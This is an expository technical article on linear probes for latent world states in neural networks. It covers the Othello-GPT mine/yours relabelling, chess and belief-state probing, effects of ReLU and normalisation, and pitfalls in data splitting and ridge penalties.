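# Linear probing of latent world states and how architecture affects what a probe can read

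## Hidden states, world states and linear probes

A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity encodes some variable. The variable might be whether a disc sits on a certain square of a game board, or how fast an object in a video is moving. Without changing the network, researchers run it on many inputs, record the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and look for a weighted sum of those numbers that tracks the variable. If the same weighted sum also works on inputs not used in the fitting, the network's activity encodes the variable in about the most accessible form possible.

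Probes take little compute, and they have become common evidence in the debate over whether a network trained only to predict moves, words or video frames also builds a model of the process behind them. A high probe score can result from training or from the network's architecture, because some components can make a variable readable, or hide it, before any training.

Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a classifier at every layer of several image-recognition networks and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. People usually cite their paper as the origin, although Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues fitted classifiers to word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words.

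### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of functions, called layers, that each take a list of numbers and return another list. The list a layer returns for one position in a text or one time step in a video is called a hidden state. It is a vector, typically with several hundred to several thousand coordinates.

Most layers take weighted sums of their inputs and then apply a nonlinear activation function to each sum. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU is similar but smooth, and tanh maps every number to the range from −1 to 1. Without an activation function, a chain of a hundred such layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

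In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a layer does not replace the hidden state but adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the running total, the residual stream, as

h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of [attention output + MLP output]

where h(0) is the vector for the input itself. Attention carries information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately: it takes weighted sums, applies the activation function, and takes weighted sums again. Because everything is added, whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer happens to cancel it, and a probe may pick up such leftovers long after the network has any use for them.

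A normalisation layer rescales a hidden state to a standard size. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, and LayerNorm subtracts their mean first. RMSNorm therefore turns (1, 1) and (3, 3) into the same vector, removing the difference in length. Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations, arguing that for a fixed input it does little more than multiply by a constant. This simplification is reasonable for studying a single input but not safe for probing, because a probe has to work across thousands of inputs and the constant differs between them.

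### Latent world states

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) distinguishes between the world, the observations it produces, and the internal state that a network computes from them. The latent world state consists of the variables in the world that the observations do not directly include.

In the board game Othello, a player flips a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. If a network receives only the names of the squares played, in order, the board position is latent. The moves determine the position completely, but only through the rules, and a disc in the middle of the board may have changed colour many times since it was placed.

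A swinging pendulum has a continuous state, made up of its angle and angular velocity. If the network receives one angle per time step, the velocity is latent, because a single angle is consistent with a swing in either direction. The difference between two successive angles, divided by the time between them, closely approximates the velocity.

That subtraction is itself a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear probe on the two raw readings, with no network at all, would recover the velocity almost perfectly. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the input would yield it. They also point out that this condition often excludes models. By a theorem of Takens, if a system has n state variables, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity will generally contain a smooth, reversible copy of the whole state. For the pendulum,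 that is five readings. The copy may be curved, in which case a linear probe would read it badly, but the information is already in the input.

### The probe itself

For a continuous variable y, such as the velocity, the probe predicts

ŷ = w·h + c

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one per coordinate, and c is a constant. Least squares picks the w and c that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible on one set of examples. The score comes from a different, held-out set:

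R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

with ȳ the average of y. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe does no better than always guessing the average. On held-out data the score can also fall below zero. The scale flatters a little: at an R² of 0.9 the typical error is still about a third of the variable's own standard deviation.

For a discrete variable, the usual probe is logistic regression. With two classes, it computes the same weighted sum and converts it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c)). With more classes, such as empty, black and white for a square on the board, it computes one sum per class, and the softmax function converts the sums into probabilities that add up to one. The score is accuracy on held-out examples. A two-class probe draws a flat boundary through the space of hidden states and assigns one class to each side. Both kinds of fit are convex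 problems, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

Probes are restricted to linear functions partly to keep the result from being trivial. The list of moves determines the Othello board, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the board from the moves by itself, and its success would reveal nothing about the network. A layer cannot add information about the world that its input lacked, but it can put information into a form that is easier to use. A linear probe tests whether the information can be read with a single weighted sum. This is a natural test because the next layer also starts by computing weighted sums.

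### Four hidden states

A small example shows what this restriction prevents a probe from reading. A hidden state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and four inputs produce the four states in the table. Two bits, a and b, describe the world. Their exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| Hidden state (x₁, x₂) | a | b | a xor b | After two ReLU neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
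| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) |

To read *a*, the probe puts a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and 0 on the second. The prediction is exact, so R² is 1. Swapping the weights predicts *b* exactly too.

No weighted sum of a and b plus a constant can equal their exclusive-or. For any such sum w₁a + w₂b + c, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the values at (0, 1) and (1, 0). But the values of the exclusive-or add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Least squares sets both weights to zero and predicts one half for every state, which gives an R² of 0. A classifier with a straight boundary can get at most three of the four states right, for instance by computing "a or b", which is wrong only at (1, 1).

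The hidden state still determines the exclusive-or completely, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a variable is absent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* from Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on Othello moves. Linear probes on that model distinguish "mine" from "yours" far better than black from white, though each labelling is the exclusive-or of the other with whose turn it is.

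The last column of the table shows how an activation function can make the exclusive-or readable by a linear probe. *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)* (Cinar and Gaussier, 2020) reproduces a solution from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, with two ReLU neurons that compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The first output minus twice the second is the exclusive-or, so a probe on the new hidden state reads it perfectly. However, (0, 1) and (1, 0) now produce the same hidden state, so the best R² for a drops from 1 to 0.5.

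### Three claims behind one score

People who report a high probe score often say that the network "represents" the variable, which can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that the variable is linearly decodable, which is all that the probe's score measures directly. Even this claim depends on the choice of test data. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, distinguishes weak decodability, where the test inputs resemble the training inputs, from strong decodability, where the same probe must still work after a deliberate change to the factors that the variable depends on.

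A stronger claim is that the variable accounts for much of the variance of the hidden states. In the table, a accounts for half of it. If the second coordinate is multiplied by ten, a probe still reads a with an R² of 1, but a accounts for only about 1% of the variance. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, measure this by regressing the hidden state on the variable. They call the result reverse R² and the probe's own score forward R². In a simulation with two latent variables, a ReLU network with random weights reached a forward R² close to 1 once it was about a hundred neurons wide, while its reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. A network of 1,024 neurons, trained to report the two variables with a penalty on large weights, scored above 0.99 on both measures, so forward R² alone could not distinguish it from the random network.

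Most readers care about whether the network uses the variable to produce its output, which a probe alone cannot show. Suppose the next layer multiplies x₁ by zero. The probe still reads a just as accurately, but no information about a passes through that layer. To test whether the network uses the variable, one has to change the hidden state and observe the output.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, probed and overwrote hidden states in a vision transformer that counts squares and rectangles in simple images. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and keeps a hidden state for each. In the final layers, probes recovered the total count from an object's patch with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's hidden state with one from an image with a different count did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes did poorly, yet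 the same replacement changed the answer from one object to two. This suggests that a network can use information that a linear probe can't easily decode. However, the experiment used only one network and 20 pairs of images. Overwriting also replaces everything in the hidden state, so the middle-layer result shows that the patch matters, but not that the network uses a count stored there.

The gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses can also vary between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept's parent in a hierarchy was linearly decodable in all four language models studied. Pushing hidden states along the directions found this way changed the predicted words fairly reliably in Llama 3.1 8B, but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B.

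### Where architecture comes in

Architecture can alter the first of these claims without any learning. A layer with a residual stream might add a third coordinate to the four hidden states, using a ReLU neuron whose weights were not chosen with the exclusive-or in mind, such as x₃ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5). The exclusive-or then equals −1 − x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, a formula that a linear probe will find. Almost any other random weights would work, provided the neuron is on for some of the four states and off for others. Without the ReLU, x₃ would be another weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, and no linear probe could read the exclusive-or, whatever the weights.

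Something similar happens in real networks. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network that still had its random starting weights. The probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the later layers, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU.

A network's architecture can also hide information from a probe. If a network encoded the pendulum's speed in the length of the hidden state, with (1, 1) for slow and (3, 3) for fast, a probe could read the speed perfectly just before an RMSNorm layer but not at all just after it. This difference would not depend on training. So if a probe for the pendulum's velocity scores 0.95 on one network and 0.80 on a network of another design, the gap may reflect what each network has learned, or it may have existed when both still had random weights.

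## Choosing the variable and its encoding

Before fitting a probe, a researcher has to choose which variable to predict and how to encode it as labels. Changing the encoding reversed the result of the best-known experiment on latent world states, in which researchers probed a transformer for the board state in games of Othello.

### Black, white and empty

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue games of Othello. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start filled). They trained one version on about 110,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave neither version the rules or any hint that a board exists.

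The top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% for the same network before training. Memorisation does not explain this, because the error rate on the test games was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes at every layer to predict whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" is right 53% of the time. The best linear probe reached 79.6%, not far above the 71 to 73% that linear probes reached on a copy of the network with random weights. A nonlinear probe, a small MLP with one layer of ReLU neurons, reached 98.3%. Nonlinear probes never passed 75% on the random network, so the MLP was not just computing the board from the moves itself. They concluded that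 the network represented the board, but in a nonlinear form.

### Mine and yours

That conclusion lasted only a few months. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a project of about 20 hours that began with a search for interpretable neurons and circuits. Some neurons were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 when black was to move, and to the opposite colours when white was to move. Relative to the player to move, both cases are the same configuration, with the opponent's disc ("theirs") on D1 and the player's own disc ("mine") on E2.

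According to Nanda, before the result was known, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing something from a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, expected the representation itself to be nonlinear.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the network's weights and changed only the labels, from black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty. The mine/yours column in the table comes from their paper. The other columns are Li and colleagues' error rates converted to accuracies.

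| Layer | Linear, black/white, random weights | Linear, black/white, trained | Nonlinear, black/white, random weights | Nonlinear, black/white, trained | Linear, mine/yours, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3% | 78.1% | 74.5% | 88.7% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 79.5% | 74.6% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 79.6% | 74.5% | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 79.4% | 74.2% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 71.7% | 78.9% | 74.0% | 97.6% | 99.0% |
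| 6 | 71.5% | 78.4% | 73.8% | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| 7 | 71.3% | 77.8% | 73.8% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 71.1% | 76.9% | 73.6% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

A linear probe trained on mine/yours labels is more accurate at every layer than a nonlinear probe trained on black/white labels. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks and found nearly the same accuracies. Accuracy was about 75% at every layer for black/white and rose from 90.8% to 99.5% for mine/yours.

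The 90.9% figure that Nanda and colleagues report almost certainly belongs to the output of the first layer, although they label it as a reading from the start of the residual stream, before any layer has acted. At that point the residual stream contains information about only the latest move, and they report elsewhere that a probe there can tell empty squares from occupied ones just 76.8% of the time.

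The two papers report very different random-weight baselines. Nanda and colleagues report 34 to 37%, far below the 53% that always answering "empty" would score. Picking one of three labels at random would score about a third, so the fit may have failed. Li and colleagues' 71 to 73% is more believable, but it is for the black/white labels. Neither paper has a usable random-weight score for mine/yours.

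### Why the old labels failed

The relation between the two labellings is a small piece of algebra. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc belongs to the player to move exactly when the two signs agree, so the relative label is m = c·t. Since t² = 1, it follows that

c = m·t

A product of two ±1 variables is the exclusive-or again, in different notation.

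Suppose the hidden state stores m along one direction and t along another. A linear probe for c can use m only to the extent that m and c are correlated. But the average of m·c is the average of t, which is close to zero because the players alternate. Similarly, t helps only if one side regularly owns more of the discs. For example, a black disc that nobody flips for ten moves keeps the same absolute label, while the network's code for it changes sign on every move. The examples therefore cancel when a probe has to fit all ten moves with one set of weights.

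A probe that recognises every empty square but guesses the colour of every disc would score 53% for the empty squares plus half of the remaining 47%, or about 76%. The linear black/white probes of Li and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues scored close to this, between 74% and 80% at every layer. Nanda and colleagues report 74 to 75%, apart from 62% at their first reading. For these labels, that reading probably comes from before the first layer, since their nonlinear probe matches Li and colleagues' layer 1 only at the second reading. Empty squares are easy to recognise because a square is occupied if its name has appeared in the list of moves, which is a linear function of the input. Recognising them probably also accounts for most of what the probes found in random networks.

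The old labels also work if the probe is fitted only to moves where black is to play, because t is then constant. Nanda found that such a probe is nearly perfect on those moves and works reasonably well on white's moves if one reverses its answers.

The relabelling helps the probe, but only by supplying whose turn it is, which anyone can work out by counting the moves. The difficult part is tracking the flips. Garg (2026) calculates in *How High Is 0.6?* that a rule that records who placed each disc and ignores every flip is right about 80% of the time. The old linear probes therefore gave no evidence that the network tracks flips, but the new ones do.

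A plausible reason for the network to use relative labels is that one set of weights can then serve both players, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both once their colours are swapped. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that at each step draw only on the moves of the player about to play, and others that draw only on the opponent's.

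Whether a variable is linearly decodable depends on the coordinates chosen to express it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. One researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, while another could call it a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's formula.

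### Changing the board inside the network

Both groups also tested whether the network uses the board that their probes read. They altered the hidden states to change the encoded contents of one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board.

Li and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the hidden state until the nonlinear probe's output matched the altered board. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards, because after a single edit, later layers can restore information about the original position. They then compared the altered board's N legal moves with the network's N most probable moves, counting both wrongly included and missing moves as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 across 1,000 positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 across 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach.

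With a linear probe the edit becomes a single addition,

h′ = h + α·d

where d is the probe's direction for, say, "mine" on a given square, and α sets the strength. Nanda and colleagues applied it at every layer. Flipping a disc this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. The older method scored 0.12 and 0.11 on the same two tasks. So the simpler edit is at least as good, which is better evidence for the relative encoding than the probe's accuracy alone.

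The success of the first method now looks like weaker evidence for a nonlinear code. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe learned to read m and t and combine them. If so, following its gradient would have moved the hidden state along the linear direction anyway.

Editing one layer at a time gives more mixed results. Hazineh and colleagues could steer the predictions mainly from the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had almost no effect, although the probe was close to its highest accuracy there. In a network with only one layer, a probe could read the board, but editing it did not change the predicted moves as it should have.

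### Belief states

An observer who knows the rules of Othello and has seen the moves knows the exact state of the board. In most processes, the observations don't fully determine the state, so the latent variable could be either the actual state of the world or the belief state, which is the probability that an ideal observer assigns to each possible state given the data so far.

The standard setting for this is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between a few unobserved states and emits a visible symbol at each step. These states belong to the world and are distinct from a network's hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a model called Mess3, which has three states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or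 moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's letter with probability 0.85 or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of one third. If the first symbol is A, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance that the state would emit an A, and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Suppose that the next symbol is B:

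| Step | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after seeing A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After the possible move | 0.7725 | 0.1138 | 0.1138 |
| Times the chance of emitting B | 0.0579 | 0.0967 | 0.0085 |
| Divided by their sum, 0.1632 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The second row allows for movement. State A, for example, gets 0.85 × 0.9 from staying and 0.075 × 0.05 from each of the other two. After A and then B, the observer leans towards state B but has not given up on A. If the second symbol had been another A, the belief would have been 0.975, 0.013 and 0.013. In matrix form, the whole update for a symbol x is

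η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)·**1**)

where η is the row of beliefs, T(x) contains the joint probabilities of emitting x and moving from one state to another, and **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the sum of the entries above it.

Each belief is three numbers that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, which is useful because a probe is unlikely to produce such a detailed pattern by accident.

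Shai and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer with 64-coordinate hidden states to predict the next symbol. They collected its final residual stream at every position of every possible input sequence, calculated the correct belief for each, and fitted a linear regression from the 64 coordinates to the three probabilities. The mean squared error was 0.0004, which corresponds to being off by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.0003 when they used the hidden state after the last LayerNorm. A regression fitted on only 20% of the examples did about as well on held-out data, and the error fell steadily as the transformer trained. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

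Results on Mess3 alone do not show that the network represents more than its next-symbol prediction. The probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A, and the same goes for B and C. The beliefs are therefore a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, so a linear probe that recovers the beliefs could be reading only those probabilities.

A second process separates beliefs from next-bit predictions. It emits two random bits, then their exclusive-or, and repeats. An observer who does not know where the cycle began passes through 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of beliefs that the regression recovered from the network, and compared it with the distance between the correct beliefs. The R² was 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-bit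 predictions. This time, the regression worked only when they joined the residual streams of all layers into one long vector, so a researcher who probed just the last layer would have reported a failure.

A network need not store beliefs in linear form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly without doing so. They also mention follow-up work that found the linear form in recurrent networks. Their own experiments use at most five world states. A real board game has far more possible positions than the hidden state has coordinates, so a network could hold the beliefs only in compressed form.

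Whether a probe targets the actual state or the belief affects what counts as a good score. After a single A, even an ideal observer names the state of Mess3 correctly only 85% of the time, so a probe for the actual state cannot do better. The belief is a function of the input, so a probe can in principle predict it exactly.

### Squares that share their structure

The probes on Othello-GPT treat each combination of square and label as unrelated to the others. That makes 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, with 512 weights each. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, gave the probe some knowledge of what a board is. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label (mine, yours or empty), plus a linear map that turns the hidden state into a matrix B. The score for label f on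 square r is

score = rᵀ B f

This is still a linear probe because B depends linearly on the hidden state, but its 192 directions must be built from shared parts. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per label, it matched the ordinary probe's 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights instead of 98,304. When Lee and colleagues reduced the ordinary probe to the same size with truncated singular value decomposition, a general-purpose compression method that keeps only the most important directions, accuracy fell to 85%.

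The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board, which no one had given to the network or the probe. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in vector space are also its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between two squares explain 54% of the variance in their vectors' similarity. Some of this comes from the games rather than the network, since the figure was still 24% for a probe trained on the same boards but with a random code in place of the hidden states. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself multiplies such vectors together, and their method works only if the researcher already knows what structure to look for.

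Another option is to probe for a change instead of a position. Nanda and colleagues could read which discs the latest move had flipped. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, probed for whether a move was legal and, if not, whether it was played on an occupied square, failed to trap any discs, or was played out of turn. Linear probes on layer 5 separated legal moves from illegal ones and told the three violations apart.

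### Chess and the moment of reading

In Othello-GPT, every token is a complete move. Chess notation usually spreads a move over several tokens, so the researcher also has to decide at which tokens the board has a definite state.

For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained 8- and 16-layer transformers on 16 million human games, written as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" with one character per token. The probes had 13 labels for each square: empty, or one of six pieces in either colour. Following the Othello result, Karvonen fitted one set of probes for white's moves and another for black's. The best probe on the 16-layer network classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% on a network with random weights. The Othello papers do not include this comparison for mine/yours labels.

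To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen deleted the piece it was about to move by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece from the residual stream. The share of the network's moves that were legal without the piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. The edit also made other pawns harder to read.

After the "f" in "Nf3", the move is incomplete and the knight's position is undefined. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) therefore reads activations only at the full stop after each move number. White is always to move at that point, so "mine" always means white, and labelling pieces by player to move is the same as labelling them by colour. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) instead uses the hidden state at the last token of every move, by either player, and labels pieces by absolute colour. If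 a linear probe scores poorly in that setup, the choice of labels should be ruled out as the cause before the network is blamed.

### What to record

Researchers should first write down the coordinates they used, including any they tried and dropped. The choice of coordinates matters outside games too. If a pendulum can swing over the top, its angle jumps from 180° to −180° between two almost identical positions, and a linear probe on smoothly changing hidden states cannot reproduce that jump. The sine and cosine of the angle change smoothly there. A score for "the angle" means little unless the reader knows whether the probe predicted the angle itself or its sine and cosine.

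A description of the time step should include more than the token. Nanda and colleagues found that probe accuracy dropped towards the end of a game, when the network often determined its legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Li and colleagues found that their nonlinear probes did best on squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not too long. An average over all moves hides both effects, and two studies that sample different stages of the game can get different scores from the same network.

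It also matters which parts of the state can change. The four centre squares in Othello are never empty, and an occupied square never becomes empty again. After the first attention layer, a probe distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy, so the informative part of a three-way score is the accuracy on discs, especially those that have been flipped. In chess, many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game, and a probe can predict them from how far into the text it is. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* leaves these pieces out of the score. Without them, features from the first layer of the chess network, where linear probes find very little of the board, had an F1 score of 0.01 (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1).

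## Reading the activations and fitting the probe

After choosing the labels, a researcher picks a place in the network to read, runs the network on many inputs and stores the hidden states. The researcher then splits them into training and test sets, scales them, fits the probe, sets its penalty and computes a score. Most mistakes in this procedure produce a plausible but wrong score without an error message.

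### Choosing the site

"The hidden state after block 5" sounds exact, but different software returns different vectors under that description. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, compared transformers with Mamba, a recurrent design that carries information between positions in a running state instead of using attention. The comparison needed the residual stream directly after each block, before any final normalisation:

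h(i) = r(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the stream that enters block i, and m(i) is what the block adds. A Mamba block returns the two separately, so code that stores only r(i) captures the stream one block too early. Jiang found that the resulting error was 0.31 times the length of the true vector in the middle of the network and more than 0.90 times its length at either end.

The choice between r and h matters most when a variable becomes readable abruptly from one layer to the next. In small Mamba networks that Jiang trained to track parity (whether the number of 1s so far in a string of bits is odd), probes did poorly in the early layers and almost perfectly at the last layer. A researcher who read r instead of h at the last block could conclude that the network never represents parity linearly.

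Transformers can have a similar problem. In the standard code for GPT-NeoX, the design behind the Pythia language models, the list of hidden states contains the residual stream before each block, followed by the stream after the final layer normalisation. The last point on a plot of probe accuracy by layer may therefore differ from the others because of the normalisation, regardless of what the last block did. Jiang had to drop one comparison at the last block of a Pythia model because the probe had read the normalised vector while the intervention changed the unnormalised one.

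The stored array has the right shape in both cases, so the mistake is easy to miss. One check is to apply the final normalisation and output layer to the vector stored for the last block, which should reproduce the network's predictions. For earlier blocks, the stored vector should equal the stream that enters the next block.

Some models have no single obvious hidden state. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probed three models that predict how a simulated environment responds to actions. One of them, DreamerV3, combines 512 ordinary coordinates with a random part that the network draws from a set of categories. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the draws with their 1,024 probabilities, which removes some noise from the readings. Another, LeWorldModel, encodes each video frame as a vector of 192 numbers but predicts from three frames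 at a time, so they also fitted a nonlinear probe to three successive vectors joined together.

### Collecting the activations

Dropout and other sources of randomness used in training have to be off while activations are collected. The inputs also need the same preprocessing as in training, which is not always documented. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a simple environment where a dot moves between two rooms. The training code normalised the pixel values in a way that the released configuration files did not mention. When Singh gave the released network raw pixel values, its error in predicting the next hidden state was 5.1 times the error from assuming that nothing moves. With the right normalisation, the ratio was 0.41.

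A good probe score does not rule out this kind of problem. For three training runs, Singh tested networks in a simplified 32-pixel copy of the environment that looked almost identical to the original. To the network, the copy's images were about 25 times further from the training images than the training images were from each other. Planning with the networks worked worse than choosing actions at random, yet a probe for the dot's position had an R² of 0.99 throughout. The network's own predictions on the probing inputs are therefore worth checking before fitting a probe.

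### Splitting the data

The test set should consist of whole games or episodes that the probe has not seen. Splitting individual frames or moves at random is simpler, but successive frames are nearly identical. If 20% of frames are chosen at random for the test set, both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set only 4% of the time, so the other 96% of test frames have a near-duplicate in the training set.

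Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Frozen in a Frame* that splitting their data by frame rather than by episode misled them. They probed encodings of single video frames for object velocity. A still frame without motion blur does not show velocity, so the probe should have failed, but in an early version of their test it reached an R² of about 0.86. After they held out whole episodes, every velocity probe on the released LeWorldModel networks scored slightly below zero, while position probes on the same encodings scored about 0.94 to 0.98.

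Such a score can arise with a pendulum, for example. During one recorded swing, each angle occurs with one particular velocity until the pendulum turns back. A probe with hundreds of weights can fit many of these pairings by using incidental details of the images to tell the recordings apart. It can then predict roughly the right velocity for a test frame from the same swing because it was fitted to neighbouring frames, but the pairings don't hold for a new swing.

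Overlapping windows cause the same problem. In *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026), a linear probe on a 128-coordinate state scored an R² of 0.91 in one run and 0.88 in another. The paper calls these scores optimistic because windows cut from one sequence could fall on both sides of the split.

Using the stricter split does not always change the score much. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) reports a position probe fitted with a row-level split, then refitted with 193 whole trajectories held out. On those trajectories the R² was still 0.9975 to 0.9979. Position is visible in every frame, so the probe could predict it well without near-duplicates in the training set. Leakage is most misleading when the hidden state lacks the variable, because that is when a low score would be most informative.

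For the same reason, a researcher has to split sequences of text or moves into training and test sets before cutting them into positions, as Jiang does. Any cross-validation within the training set should also keep each episode in one fold. Even then, some duplicates remain in board games. Every game of Othello starts from the same position and has only four possible first moves, so the first few moves of a held-out game are never really new.

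### Scale and penalty

Many probes use ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to the squared error. It minimises

Σ(z − w·h)² + λ‖w‖²

where z is the variable and λ the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the probe from fitting noise, but it also makes the score depend on the scale of the hidden state. Suppose that there are 100 centred samples, that z has a variance of 1, that λ is 1, and that the hidden state is a single number, s·z. The best weight is then

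w = 100s / (100s² + 1)

| Hidden state | Weight | Prediction | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.99 | 0.99z | 0.9999 |
| 0.1z | 5 | 0.5z | 0.75 |
| 0.01z | 0.99 | 0.01z | 0.02 |

All three hidden states contain z exactly. To recover z from 0.1z, the probe would need a weight of 10, but the penalty shrinks the weight to 5, so every prediction is half of z. The error is also half of z, which leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. If two architectures differ only in the typical size of their hidden states, this effect can look like a difference in what they encode.

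The correlation between prediction and variable is 1 in every row, because shrinking all the predictions by the same factor does not change it. An R² well below the squared correlation therefore suggests that the penalty is too strong. More data also raises R², which would be 0.9999 in the second row with 10,000 samples.

The usual remedy is to standardise the features by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training set only. This turns 0.1z back into z. Standardising does not help if the variable is encoded in a small difference between two large coordinates. Let the hidden state be (u + 0.1z, u − 0.1z), where u has variance 1 and is unrelated to z. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 0.2z, so a linear probe could read z exactly. But with the same penalty and 100 samples, the R² is 0.89, and standardising does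 not change this because both coordinates already have variance close to 1.

A more general solution is to choose the penalty by cross-validation, which means fitting the probe with many values of λ on part of the training set and keeping the value that best predicts the rest. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the range was too narrow. Kutluozen and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 100,000, and found that switching from a fixed penalty to cross-validation doubled the R² for an untrained vision transformer but hardly changed it for the trained one.

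Singh's results may be a real case of the two-coordinate problem. Probes fitted during training gave R² values of 0.992 to 0.997 for one version of LeWorldModel and 0.931 to 0.953 for another. When Singh tested both versions on the same 4,000 frames, the scores were 0.9977 and 0.9971. Singh's explanation is that the earlier probes used far fewer samples, so the penalty dominated. The coordinates of the two versions had nearly the same average spread, but the second version distributed its variance over about 68 directions instead of 19. That plausibly left a smaller share for position, which standardising would not have fixed. But Singh also repaired the networks' normalisation statistics before the second test, so the sample size may not account for the whole difference.

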